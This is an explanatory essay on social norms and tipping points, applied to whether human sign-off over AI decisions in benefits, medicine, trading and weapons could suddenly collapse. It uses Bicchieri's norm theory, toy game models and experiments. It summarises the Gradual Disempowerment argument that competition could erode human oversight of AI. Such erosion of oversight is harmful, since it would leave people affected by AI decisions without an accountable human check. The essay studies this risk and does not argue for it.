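# Social tipping points and the norm of human authority over AI

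## What would a norm of human authority over AI be, and what would tipping mean?

A social norm is an informal rule that people in a group follow largely because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of anyone who does not. Some norms last for generations and then give way within a few years. Smoking in public without asking permission, for instance, was once ordinary and is now unacceptable in many places. Such a change reaches a social tipping point when each departure from the old rule makes further departures more likely. The political scientist Morton Grodzins borrowed the phrase from physics, where it described the small extra weight that topples a balanced object, and applied it to white families leaving American neighbourhoods as black families moved in.

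The norm of human authority over AI is the shared expectation that a human makes, approves or can overrule consequential decisions that involve AI. It is widespread today. Whether it could hold for a long time and then collapse depends partly on what kind of rule it is.

### Norms, laws, habits, beliefs and conventions

People do the same thing for different reasons, and the reasons affect how the behaviour can change. Flatmates who each clean a shared bathroom as long as the others do are following a social norm. A ban on naked sunbathing at a public beach is a law. The fine gives a bather reason to comply whatever other bathers do, and a legislature can repeal the ban on a chosen day, which nobody can do with a norm. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is a habit, since hardly anyone would stop on learning that the neighbours had stopped. A vegetarian who refuses meat at a table full of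 meat-eaters acts on a personal moral belief. Putting the fork to the left of the plate is a convention: a pattern of behaviour that each person wants to follow as long as enough others follow it. (Most of these examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011).)

Conventions and social norms both depend on other people, but only social norms come with a temptation to break them. Someone who stops using the sign language that everyone around her uses can no longer talk to them, so she loses out even if nobody objects. A flatmate who skips his turn at the chores, however, gains a free evening, at least if nobody notices. He does his share anyway because he believes that the others do theirs and think he should do his, which is roughly how the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm.

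An official who reads and signs every refusal of a benefit might be obeying a law, following a habit, acting on conscience or meeting her colleagues' expectations. An observer could not tell which. The difference matters because a change among her colleagues can tip her only if her signing depends on them.

A norm can persist even when fewer people follow it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that starving hunters among the Ik, an East African people, hunted alone so that they would not have to share their prey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a sign that the norm of sharing was still in force, since without it the hunters would have had no obligation to avoid.

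### A refusal, a diagnosis and a strike

Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* provides a usable test of which decisions are consequential. It counts a decision as significant if it has a legal effect on a person or a similarly significant effect. Three cases that would count as consequential under any such test show what the norm requires.

In a benefits office, software compares a claim with the eligibility rules and drafts a refusal, which has no force until an officer approves it. This requirement that a named person approve an automated decision before it takes effect is called human sign-off. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most of Britain's benefits system, has stated the norm in almost these terms. It says that it will not use AI in place of human judgement to deny a payment, and that a human agent always makes the final decision.

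In a hospital, an image-reading program marks a shadow on a chest scan as a probable tumour, and a doctor confirms or rejects the diagnosis before treatment begins. Patients expect this. The doctor's colleagues probably expect it too, and would think badly of a doctor who passed on the program's finding without checking it.

When a targeting system picks out a vehicle on a battlefield, a commander is expected to authorise the strike. This expectation has strong advocates but no dedicated treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), called on states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that United Nations talks in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The 128 countries involved agreed to keep talking until 2028. Russia blocked formal negotiations,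 while the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. The talks concerned the law, which may not determine the norm. Commanders may keep expecting one another to authorise each strike without a treaty, or stop expecting it even if one is adopted.

The cases also show why "makes", "approves" and "can overrule" are not interchangeable. A claimant who wins a review still gets her money, though late and perhaps after real hardship, whereas the power to overrule a strike is useless once the missile has landed.

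### Advice, approval and deciding alone

Using an AI tool is different from giving it the final say, though people often conflate the two when arguing about AI. When AI advises, it supplies information or a recommendation and a person decides. When it decides subject to approval, its decision takes effect only if a person accepts it. When it decides alone, its decision takes effect without anyone's approval, even if someone can appeal afterwards.

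| | AI advises | AI decides, subject to human approval | AI decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | A risk score tells an officer which claims to examine | Software drafts a refusal and an officer must sign it | The refusal goes out unsigned |
| Medicine | A program lists possible diagnoses for a doctor to weigh | A program enters a diagnosis and a doctor must confirm it | The diagnosis triggers treatment directly |
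| Armed force | A system marks objects of interest on a map | A system selects a target and a commander must authorise the attack | A system selects the target and attacks |

One organisation can work at several of these levels at once. According to the barristers' magazine Counsel, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine-learning model since about 2022 to score people who ask for an advance on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The model advises staff by flagging scores above a threshold for them to review. The department also lets machines decide some things alone. The minister Andrew Western (2026), in *Department for Work and Pensions*, told Parliament in January that it uses automated decision-making in some areas but does not use AI to automate decisions about access to its services. Presumably the automated decisions apply fixed rules. Claimants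 can ask for a human to review them, a right that Western (2026) restated in February in *Social Security Benefits*.

How widely AI is used is therefore weak evidence about who has authority. *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), from the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, reports that in 2024, 75% of UK financial firms used AI and 55% of their applications involved automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Among organisations of all kinds that had adopted AI, 84% said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. These figures are self-reported, and the gap between 84% and 67% suggests that some of the checking is light.

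When a person checks an AI's decisions only lightly, human approval becomes hard to distinguish from the AI deciding alone. An officer who clicks "approve" on hundreds of refusals an hour has signed off on them all, but it would be odd to say she decided them. Under the 2025 Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it, and under ICO guidance a token gesture or "rubber stamp" does not count as meaningful. According to an employment-law note from the legal publisher Chambers, this means in practice that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change the outcome. The same Act sets a lower bar for the intelligence services. Their decisions are not "entirely automated" if the process includes an opportunity for a human to accept, reject or influence the decision, though the human may not use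 that opportunity.

The Act also changed the legal default for solely automated decisions with significant effects. Until 5 February 2026, British law prohibited them, apart from narrow exceptions. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as one from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Organisations may now generally let a machine decide alone if they inform the person affected, let that person make representations and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter conditions remain for sensitive data such as health records. The law used to require something close to human approval, and now, for many decisions, it requires only that a human can overrule the machine. Officials may well continue to expect more of one another than the law requires.

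### An agency of 100 officers

In a hypothetical benefits agency, 100 case officers use the same AI system, which reads every claim and drafts an award or a refusal. By custom, no refusal goes out until an officer has read the file and signed. The software has a setting that sends refusals out unsigned, and any officer can switch it on for her own caseload and save several hours a week. No law forbids using the setting, and the managers have never ruled on it. Only the officers' expectations of one another keep it off.

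An officer abandons human sign-off when she switches the setting on. The norm can be measured by counting the officers who still sign. Counting those who use AI would not help, because that number is 100 from the first day and never changes. The count of signers is still imperfect, because colleagues cannot tell an officer who signs without reading from one who reads. If claimants keep a right of appeal to a human, a weaker form of human authority could survive even if the agency lost sign-off altogether.

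In an equilibrium, nobody has reason to change what they do, given what everyone else is doing. If all 100 officers sign, each expects disapproval if she stops, so each carries on. If all 100 have switched the setting on, an officer who went back to reading files would fall behind and perhaps look fussy, so nobody goes back. Both are equilibria, and the people, the software and even the private opinions can be the same in each.

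The tipping point between the two equilibria is the share of defectors beyond which each defection leads to more. It depends on the officers' individual thresholds, the share of others who must abandon the norm before a given officer will. Suppose the tipping point is 30%, and during a busy month 20 of the 100 officers switch the setting on. The other 80 disapprove, most of the 20 return to signing, and the norm recovers. If 35 had switched it on, they would have faced less disapproval, more officers would have reached their thresholds, and the office would have moved to the other equilibrium. The 30% is invented, and the tipping point would be different in an office with different people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same process on a larger scale. An honest community can shun a single thief, but if a large group of thieves moves in, people stop expecting honesty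 and lose their reason to be honest themselves.

Critical mass is a different quantity, the size of the smallest committed minority that can overturn an established convention. A committed minority is a group that keeps to an alternative behaviour whatever others do. The 20 officers of the busy month gave in to disapproval. Twelve who would never give in might achieve more, because their number could not fall below twelve and might eventually pass 30 as others joined. A well-known laboratory experiment put the critical mass at about 25% of the group, but it used a convention for naming things, where nobody gained by departing from the convention alone, whereas an officer who does so saves hours of work.

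### Why the question arises

The underlying worry is that the pressure to switch such settings on will grow. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest argument for expecting this. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well partly because people control them deliberately, through votes, purchases and strikes, but mostly because these institutions have needed people. States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom could withhold effort or refuse an order. Institutions tend to serve people less well when they need them less. For example, states that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can be less responsive to them.

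If AI can do the work of those people, they are needed less. Firms that keep strict human oversight would probably lose ground to competing firms that hand over control, and states face similar pressure from rival states. None of this requires a power-seeking AI system or a sudden leap in capability. Institutions also can't easily correct one another, because a company that profits from replacing people can spend the profits on influencing law and public opinion.

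Kulveit and colleagues make a parallel claim about culture, by which they mean beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media. Cultural patterns have so far needed human hosts, and a pattern that ruined its hosts tended to disappear with them. That check would weaken once AI systems also create, select and pass on culture. Culture would also change faster, and they list the faster erosion of equilibria that had helped keep societies stable as one of the dangers. They think people are already trying, out of self-interest, to weaken one norm, the stigma against romantic relationships with AI.

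They propose several possible remedies, including mandatory oversight, taxes on AI revenue, and cultural norms that support human agency and oppose AI that is overly autonomous or insufficiently accountable. But they expect measures that limit AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because the incentive to evade a restriction grows with the value it sacrifices, and restraint by some countries or firms achieves little if others don't join.

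Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and historical comparison, and do not measure how any norm has fared. For present purposes, the weakest step in their argument is the claim that competition leads to a loss of oversight. Oversight is a competitive disadvantage only if it costs more than the errors it prevents. A benefits agency also has no rivals that could take its claimants, and the pressure on it comes through its budget. The DWP expects algorithms that detect Universal Credit fraud to save £1.6 billion by 2030–31, according to the ICO. But an agency can use software to find suspicious claims and still leave every decision to an officer, so savings of this kind are a reason to use AI but only sometimes a reason to drop sign-off.

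### Three paths for the norm

"Gradual" in the paper's title describes the advance of AI and the loss of human influence across whole societies. A single norm could still decline abruptly under gradually rising pressure, and Kulveit and colleagues list where thresholds and tipping points lie as an open research question.

In the agency of 100, the norm could last. The AI system improves every year and the officers rely on its advice more and more, but after thirty years all but a few still read and sign each refusal, because disapproval of those who don't outweighs the hours saved. The norm could also erode slowly. Ninety-six officers might sign one year, 91 the next and 85 the year after, with those who stop each having their own reasons. Or all 100 might keep signing while fewer and fewer read. The norm could also flip, with 97 officers still signing after ten years and hardly any six months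 later.

Slow erosion would show up in the agency's records, at least where officers openly stop signing. Lasting stability and an abrupt flip would produce the same records until the flip. The two cases would differ in what the officers believed about one another, and in how many colleagues each officer would need to see give up before she did too.

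## What must people expect of one another for human sign-off to last?

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), Bicchieri set out which beliefs about other people sustain a norm, and she later helped turn her definitions into a way of measuring those beliefs.

### Preferences that depend on other people

Her account starts from conditional preferences, which depend on what a person believes about others. An officer with a conditional preference for signing wants to sign if she thinks her colleagues sign, and would rather not if she thinks they have stopped.

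In the book's opening chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that a large enough part of a population knows about and prefers to follow, on condition that they hold two beliefs. They must believe that enough other people follow the rule (an empirical expectation) and that enough other people think one ought to follow it (a normative expectation). Some people prefer to follow it only if they also believe that others might punish a breach. An officer has little reason to spend hours on sign-off if she believes that everyone signs but nobody cares whether she does, or that everyone praises signing but nobody does it.

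Each person has a threshold for how many others must give up human sign-off before she does too, and she gives it up when she believes that number has been reached. An officer with a threshold of 30 colleagues will stop if she believes a false rumour that 30 have stopped, and will carry on if 40 have stopped without her knowing.

A norm can exist without being followed, as the Ik's norm of sharing does. Suppose 90 of the 100 officers would sign if they expected the others to sign and to care, but after a year of staff cuts only 15 still expect this. By Bicchieri's definition, the norm still exists in the office even though hardly anyone follows it, and officers could start following it again without changing their values.

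The expectations concern a reference network, the people whose behaviour and approval matter to someone deciding whether to follow a norm. Outsiders can easily guess wrong about who these people are. In *Nudging with Care*, Bicchieri and Dimant (2019) recall being surprised that family and close friends mattered to people's decisions about sanitation in India, but neighbours did not. In the benefits agency, an officer might care only about the nine others in her team. If eight of them stop signing, they make up only 8% of the office but nearly everyone whose opinion matters to her.

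### Signing and reading

Bicchieri writes that people meet normative expectations because they fear punishment, want to please others, or accept the expectations as legitimate. Fear and the wish to please don't motivate people when nobody can see what they do, so a norm about unobserved behaviour lasts only if enough people accept it as legitimate. In the agency, fear of disapproval might therefore preserve all 100 signatures without ensuring that the signers read what they sign, because colleagues can't see whether they do.

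The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2010 experiment by Bicchieri and Chavez that shows how people behave when observers can't tell compliance from evasion. It used a version of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide money and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. Proposers could split $10 equally, keep $8 and offer $2, or let a coin decide between those two divisions. Most participants believed that others considered both the equal split and the coin fair. Proposers used the coin most often when responders would know they had used it. When responders couldn't tell an unlucky toss from a deliberate $2 offer, the deliberate offer became the most common choice. An officer who clicks "approve" without reading has a similar advantage, because observers can't tell that approval from a careful one.

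Her colleagues can infer that she reads the files only from consequences such as a low rate of successful appeals. Bicchieri warns that such inferences fail when the consequences have another cause. For example, people judge compliance with a norm against premarital sex by visible pregnancies, which contraception prevents. If the agency's software drafts accurate refusals, few appeals will succeed whether or not anyone reads the files, and the officers may go on believing that their colleagues are careful. Bicchieri hypothesises that norms about private behaviour may outlast others for this reason, then decay very quickly once people learn how many have been breaking them.

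### Diagnosing a norm

Social psychologists usually distinguish descriptive norms (what people commonly do) from injunctive norms (what people approve of). Bicchieri and Dimant object that each of these categories mixes behaviours that change in different ways. Carrying an umbrella in the rain and wearing the latest fashion are both common, but only the follower of fashion would stop because other people had. They therefore sort behaviour by whether it depends on expectations:

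- A custom, such as carrying an umbrella, meets a need, and people keep to it whatever others do or think.
- A moral rule expresses a conviction about what is right, and people who hold it also keep to it regardless.
- A descriptive norm, in their narrower sense, depends on empirical expectations alone.
- A social norm depends on both empirical and normative expectations.

Researchers find out which of these they are studying by asking people what they do, what they think others do, what they think others approve of, and whether they would act differently if those beliefs changed. Bicchieri and Dimant apply the method to child marriage. If parents marry off their daughters young because their community expects it, news that other families have begun to wait could change their minds. The same news would do little to sway parents who think an unmarried girl is in danger of rape or unwanted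 pregnancy. Those parents would first have to change their minds about the danger.

Suppose researchers put these questions to the 100 officers (all figures here are invented). Ninety-six say they sign. On average, they think that 95 of the 100 sign and that 80 believe an officer ought to. These answers show that both expectations exist, but not that either affects whether officers sign. The researchers therefore describe three imaginary situations and ask each officer whether she would still sign. The table shows how many say yes in each situation, for three kinds of rule that would produce the same behaviour today.

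| Situation | Social norm | Descriptive norm | Custom or moral rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The office as it is | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| Most colleagues sign, but few think one ought to | 31 | 90 | 94 |
| Most colleagues have stopped, but most think one ought to sign | 27 | 24 | 93 |
| Most colleagues have stopped, and few think one ought to sign | 20 | 20 | 92 |

If sign-off is a social norm, the agency loses about two-thirds of its signers when either expectation disappears. If it is a descriptive norm, only the colleagues' behaviour makes much difference. If it is a custom or a moral rule, hardly anyone changes what they do, and the researchers would have to ask the officers for their reasons to tell the two apart. A real office would have a mixture of these motives, and even in the social-norm column, 20 officers sign whatever happens.

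The method's weak point is that people predict their own behaviour badly. Bicchieri herself cites experiments from 1968 in which Latané and Darley found that people became less likely to help someone in distress as the number of bystanders grew. The participants did not notice this influence, and people who only heard the experiments described predicted that bystanders would make no difference. Officers might just as sincerely deny that their colleagues influence them. A better test would change officers' beliefs, for example by giving randomly chosen officers different (but true) reports about other teams, and count who keeps signing.

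Beliefs about approval are also hard to measure, because people may give the answer that flatters them. Krupka and Weber (2013), whose procedure the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy outlines, asked participants to rate how socially appropriate various actions were and rewarded them for matching the most common rating. This gave participants a reason to report what they thought the shared view was, even if they disagreed with it. Researchers could use the procedure to study authority over decisions by asking officers how appropriate it is to let the software refuse a claim without an officer's signature and, separately, to let it draft a refusal for an officer to sign. The questions need to be separate because researchers couldn't infer anything about unsigned refusals from a high rating for drafting.

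Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood (2013) hold that a norm exists only if a significant proportion of the group themselves have the corresponding attitude, and a significant proportion know that they do. If every officer privately thought sign-off pointless but believed that the others valued it, sign-off would be a norm by Bicchieri's definition but not by theirs. Hers seems more useful for predicting what such an office would do, since its officers would keep signing.

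### When behaviour and approval conflict

The table treats the two expectations as equally important for a social norm. In *Do the right thing*, Bicchieri and Xiao (2009) tested which prevails when they conflict. They used the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, divides a sum of money and the other must accept the result. Some dictators learned what most earlier participants had done, some learned what most had said one ought to do, and some learned both. "Fair" meant giving at least 40% of the money, and "selfish" meant giving 20% or less. In the two conflicting conditions, dictators learned either that most earlier participants had been selfish but approved of fairness, or that most had been fair but approved of selfishness.

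The evidence is weaker than the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests when it says that only the information about behaviour had an effect when the messages conflicted. Raihani and McAuliffe (2014) point out in *Dictator Game Giving* that the share of dictators who divided the money fairly did not differ between the two conflicting conditions, which suggests that both kinds of message had a similar influence. The difference appeared only when Bicchieri and Xiao analysed the dictators' beliefs. Dictators who expected others to be fair were more likely to be fair themselves. *Do the Right Thing* reports that beliefs about what others approved of had no significant effect once the analysis accounted for beliefs about what others did. But the researchers could not assign beliefs at random, and a selfish dictator may expect selfishness from others because she is selfish herself, or because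 that expectation excuses her. The experiment also lacked a group that received no information.

Raihani and McAuliffe found the opposite pattern in their own test with 1,200 dictators, who each had $1 to divide. They told some dictators that most players gave at least 20 cents, or at least 50 cents, and told others that "it is suggested" that they give those amounts. Control groups got an irrelevant fact about the ages of people on the recruitment website. The suggestions made dictators more likely to give at least the target, while the statements about other players' behaviour had no apparent effect. Across both kinds of message, 69% of dictators given the 20-cent target met it, and 56% of those given the 50-cent target did.

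The later experiment makes it risky to assume that what people do always influences others more than what they say. It doesn't refute Bicchieri and Xiao, because none of its dictators received conflicting messages, and an unattributed suggestion is not a report of what other players approve of. Officers who see colleagues skip sign-off while still praising it may well skip it too, but two small-stakes games with strangers can't settle whether they will.

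### Who stops first, and what changes next

There is another reason to expect behaviour to change first when people abandon a norm. Bicchieri and Dimant report that people tend to infer that others approve of a common behaviour, but don't necessarily infer that an approved behaviour is common. Punishment also becomes less effective when many people break a rule.

In the agency, the empirical expectation would probably fall first. An officer sees several colleagues letting refusals go out unsigned and concludes that people no longer sign. She then infers that they see nothing wrong in stopping and would not object if she stopped too. A memo insisting that sign-off still matters might then achieve little, because it would tell her what the managers approve of without changing her belief about what her colleagues do. The order could be reversed if the officers first discovered that few of them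 had ever valued sign-off.

Somebody has to stop following the norm while both expectations are still in place. Bicchieri calls the people who start a new fashion trendsetters, and gives the example of the miniskirt, introduced by Mary Quant in the 1960s. In her model, a trendsetter prefers the new garment whatever anyone else wears. A follower already owns long skirts and trousers and would have to pay for a miniskirt, but she buys one because she wants above all to be in fashion. Bicchieri notes that a change often spreads because people believe a critical mass has formed, even when it hasn't, so a vocal minority or a celebrity's endorsement may be enough.

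The model leaves out disapproval because a fashion is a descriptive norm. The first person to break a social norm may suffer heavily for it alone, even if many others would welcome the norm's end and share the benefit. The first officer to switch on the unsigned setting is therefore likely to have little to fear from her colleagues, perhaps because she is about to retire or is so respected for her judgement that nobody would accuse her of laziness. A respected officer would probably be more dangerous to the norm than one about to retire, because others would be readier to follow her example.

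### Regret over choosing AI

Expectations about colleagues already affect how people feel about using AI. In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) asked people living in Britain to imagine being new employees at a consulting firm, writing a market analysis for a client. They could get help from a senior analyst or from an AI tool such as ChatGPT. Participants read which one they had chosen and which one their colleagues (or, in other versions, their manager) usually consulted. In every version the client was disappointed with the report, and participants then rated their regret on a five-item scale.

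Participants regretted their choice more when it went against the prevailing practice. On average, they also regretted choosing AI more than choosing the analyst, but this gap narrowed when others normally used AI. Whether the example came from colleagues or from the manager made no significant difference. Participants also blamed AI less than they blamed a human adviser, which increased their regret at having chosen it, perhaps because they had nobody else to hold responsible.

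If sign-off followed the same pattern, each officer who stopped signing would make it easier for the next to stop, apart from any change in how much colleagues disapproved. An officer who let a wrongful refusal go out unsigned would blame herself much more if everyone else signed than if hardly anyone did. However, Kornowicz and colleagues studied AI as an adviser. The employee in their story takes guidance, finishes the report and submits it, so a human has the final say whether or not AI use is normal in the firm. Participants also rated regret over a choice they had not made themselves, and they learned only what others usually did, not what others thought right. A test of final authority would describe an office where everybody uses the software, vary only whether colleagues let its refusals go out unsigned, and measure both what participants choose and how they feel when a refusal turns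 out to be wrong.

### Habit and conscience

The main objection to Bicchieri's account is that many people who follow a norm do not seem to consult their expectations of others. One officer signs because she has signed every refusal for twenty years, and another would sign even if nobody else in the building did. If most officers resemble these two, beliefs about colleagues could change a lot with little effect on sign-off, and there might be no tipping point.

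Bicchieri agrees that people usually follow norms automatically, but replies that beliefs and preferences are dispositions, which may show only when something disturbs them. A man who tells the truth without thinking may never have considered what he would do among habitual liars. If he began to lie in their company, that would show his honesty had always been conditional on other people's honesty. She also borrows the philosopher David Lewis's point that a habit remains under people's rational control if they would drop it once it stopped serving their desires.

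The reply is persuasive but incomplete, because habit can keep the norm steady for longer and also make its collapse more sudden. Officers who sign by habit may not notice the first ten colleagues who stop. If a staff meeting or a newspaper story then draws everyone's attention to the defections, many officers may reconsider at once.

Automatic behaviour also depends on cues. Bicchieri argues that a norm guides people only when something in the situation brings it to mind, which is why someone who tips at a roadside diner may not tip in a foreign country. An officer who sees one claimant's file at a time might think of herself as judging a case, while an officer who sees a list with an "approve all" button might think of herself as clearing a backlog. Changing the screen could therefore weaken sign-off even if the officers' expectations of one another stayed the same.

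She largely concedes the point about conscience. People who would sign regardless of what others did are following a moral rule, and the same act can be a moral rule for one person and a social norm for another. She adds that even moral commitments can give way in extreme conditions, as the testimony of concentration-camp survivors and SS officers shows. It therefore matters how many people would sign regardless. If 60 of the 100 officers would, no change in expectations could push the count below 60, but if only 20 would, the norm could almost disappear. Researchers would have to count these people before the norm comes under pressure, because afterwards it is too easy to explain every officer who kept signing as a person of conscience and every officer who stopped as a conditional follower.

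## Is human authority over AI a convention or a costly restraint?

Human sign-off is a convention, like a shared sign language, if an organisation that let its AI system approve decisions alone would lose by it even when nobody objected. For example, its partners' systems might accept only decisions with a human name on them. Sign-off is a costly restraint if the organisation would gain by dropping it when nobody objected, as a flatmate gains by skipping his chores. In that case, only disapproval or punishment makes sign-off worth keeping.

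Research on tipping points in conventions may not apply to costly restraints. Cardillo and Masuda (2019), in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, simulated 10,000 agents who could cooperate or defect and tended to copy whoever earned more, then added "zealots" who always cooperated. In the stag hunt, a game in which cooperating pays best only if enough others cooperate, the ordinary agents jumped from almost no cooperation to full cooperation once zealots made up about 15% of the population. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each agent earns more by defecting whatever the others do, zealots made little difference.

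However, a critical mass also appeared in the prisoner's dilemma when Cardillo and Masuda changed the rule agents used to copy one another, or put the agents on a network with a few very well-connected members. Their zealots were also there to establish cooperation, whereas the worry about AI is that people will abandon it. Someone who abandons a costly restraint benefits from doing so, and therefore doesn't need a zealot's commitment.

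### Sign-off as a convention

In a hypothetical group of organisations that exchange decisions and records, all use the same AI system for advice and differ only in whether a person or the AI system gives final sign-off. A share *x* of them already use AI sign-off. Each organisation benefits from having the same arrangement as its partners, so human sign-off is worth *a*(1 − *x*) to it and AI sign-off is worth *bx*, where *a* is the value of human sign-off when everyone uses it and *b* is the value of AI sign-off when everyone uses that.

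Switching pays once *bx* is greater than *a*(1 − *x*), which happens when *x* exceeds *a*/(*a* + *b*). The table sets *a* at 10.

| Share already using AI sign-off | Human sign-off pays | AI sign-off pays if *b* = *a* | AI sign-off pays if *b* = 3*a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 7.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 75% | 2.5 | 7.5 | 22.5 |

The tipping point is 50% if the two arrangements are equally good, 25% if AI sign-off is three times as good, and 1% if it is 99 times as good. It falls as *b* grows but never reaches zero, because the first organisation to switch would have no partner to match.

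The tipping point depends only on the ratio of *b* to *a*, so better AI does not always lower it. Good advice from an AI system also improves the decisions that people sign. If progress doubled both *a* and *b*, the tipping point would not change.

### Sign-off as a costly restraint

Now suppose that an organisation gains *g*, perhaps in staff hours saved, by giving the AI system the final say, whatever other organisations do. It also loses *s*(1 − *x*) through the disapproval of organisations that still require human sign-off, and this loss shrinks as others delegate. Keeping sign-off brings no gain or loss. Delegating is therefore worthwhile once *g* is greater than *s*(1 − *x*), so the tipping point is *x* = 1 − *g*/*s*. With *s* set at 10, the tipping point falls as *g* rises, as follows.

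| Gain from delegating (*g*) | Payoff to the first organisation that delegates | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −8 | 80% |
| 6 | −4 | 40% |
| 9 | −1 | 10% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

At *g* = 10 the norm falls without a committed minority, because the first organisation loses nothing by delegating and the others then gain by following. Below *g* = 10, a count of the organisations that keep sign-off could be misleading. As *g* rises from 2 to 9, each organisation still does best to keep sign-off while all the others do, so the count need not change, but the share of defectors needed to topple the norm drops from 80% to 10%. The laboratory figure of about 25% for naming conventions is not a useful guide here, because a quarter of the organisations would be far too few at *g* = 2 and more than enough at *g* = 9.

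Both models are illustrations with invented numbers. They treat all organisations as identical and equally influenced by one another, and they leave out the law, the cost of switching and the people the decisions affect. If delegation harms everyone a little, for instance by weakening public trust, all the organisations could end up worse off after the norm has fallen, even though each gained by delegating.

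The restraint model also assumes that others notice every breach. If they notice only half of breaches, the expected disapproval halves, and the tipping point at *g* = 2 falls from 80% to 60%. If they notice one in five, the tipping point falls to zero.

### Records, hiring, medicine, trading and weapons

The case for calling human sign-off a convention is strongest where organisations share liability rules and audit formats. Suppose insurers cover a decision only if a named person approved it, and auditors' forms have a box for the name. A hospital that let its AI system approve decisions alone would have uninsured decisions and incomplete files, even if nobody objected in principle. If many hospitals switched, insurers would start to cover AI approvals and auditors would ask for system logs. A hospital that still relied on signatures might then have trouble with its insurers and auditors.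 Such a convention would keep people signing decisions but would not ensure that they read what they sign.

People can also come to disapprove of those who break a convention. In *The Rules We Live By*, Bicchieri gives the example of traffic rules. Drivers follow them to avoid collisions, but they also blame a reckless driver for endangering others. Similarly, an organisation might resent a partner whose unsigned decisions exposed it to a lawsuit.

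Most of the other cases look more like restraints. An employer who lets software reject applicants unread saves time whether or not other employers do the same. Rejected applicants seldom know who or what turned them down, so disapproval is probably weak. In medicine, a doctor's signature is partly a convention, since it may be necessary for a referral or a payment, but dropping it would also save the doctor time. Disapproval is probably stronger than in hiring, because patients and colleagues expect a doctor to have judged the case.

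In trading, people have largely stopped approving each decision. Kulveit and colleagues list trading among the areas where people have already delegated some choices to algorithms. A trader who approved every order by hand would be too slow for some markets, and the buyer has little reason to care whether a person approved the order. With a large *g* and an *s* close to zero, the restraint model predicts that no norm of approving each trade would survive. People could still keep the power to set limits or switch the system off.

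An army that lets its weapons select and attack targets may gain speed even if no other army does so. It may gain more if its rivals do too, because a commander who had to authorise each strike would then face faster opponents. Suppose the gain is 2 when no other army delegates these decisions and rises linearly to 8 when all do. With *s* still at 10, the tipping point is 50%, compared with 80% if the gain stays at 2. Competing firms could face the same escalation. Kulveit and colleagues add that firms and workers invest less in skills they expect AI to replace. This could leave fewer people able to check an AI system's decisions and make human sign-off more expensive.

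On balance, human authority over AI is more a costly restraint than a convention. Each officer in the agency of 100 saves hours by switching on the unsigned setting, whether or not anyone else does. Treating human authority as a convention explains why some organisations would hesitate to give it up even if nobody disapproved, but that explanation depends on paperwork that insurers, auditors and legislators can rewrite.

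### How expectations change the game

Bicchieri's work suggests that tipping models built for conventions are relevant to sign-off even if it is a costly restraint. She argues that social norms arise in mixed-motive games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, where people's interests conflict but they could all gain by cooperating. Suppose two officers share an office's reputation, and each decides whether to read her files before signing. Without a norm, each would most like to skip the reading while the other does it, but a norm reorders the preferences of those who follow it.

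| Outcome for one officer | Without the norm | With the norm, while expectations hold |
|---|---|---|
| Both read | Second best | Best |
| Both skip | Third best | Second best |
| She skips, her colleague reads | Best | Third best |
| She reads, her colleague skips | Worst | Worst |

In the middle column, skipping is better for her whatever her colleague does. In the right-hand column, she prefers to do what her colleague does, so the officers are playing a coordination game with two equilibria. Disapproval has the same effect in the restraint model. Without it, delegating is always better than signing by *g*. If people disapprove and *s* is greater than *g*, there are two equilibria, as in the agency of 100.

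The change lasts only while each person expects enough others to follow the norm. An officer can't be sure whether a colleague follows it or just sees a chance to save time. According to Bicchieri, the officer cooperates if she thinks her colleague is likely enough to follow the norm, and she revises that estimate when she sees a defection. If the estimate falls too far, she goes back to the preferences in the middle column.

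*Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms* (Bicchieri and Sontuoso, 2020) gives a formula for these preferences. When someone breaks a norm, her satisfaction equals her material payoff minus *k* times the largest loss it causes any norm-follower, where *k* measures how much she cares about the norm. If skipping a file gains her 2 and makes someone else lose 5, she reads it as long as *k* is above 0.4. In their 2015 version, the deduction applies only if she believes that all the other players will follow some rule. One expected defector could then remove her whole reason to comply, whereas *s*(1 − *x*) shrinks a little with each defection. Most people's responses to defection are probably somewhere between these two.

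### How cooperation decays

Economists study this kind of restraint with public-goods games, in which each player can keep her money or pay it into a fund that benefits the whole group. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999), 112 students played in groups of four. Each had 20 tokens per round, and every token paid into the fund returned 0.4 tokens to each member. A player therefore lost 0.6 tokens for each one she contributed, while the group's total rose by 0.6.

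The students played ten rounds in which they could do nothing about free riders. In groups that stayed together, they contributed an average of 7.5 tokens a round, but only 3.2 in the last. In groups that Fehr and Gächter reshuffled every round, they contributed an average of 3.7 tokens a round and 1.9 in the last, when 75% of players gave nothing.

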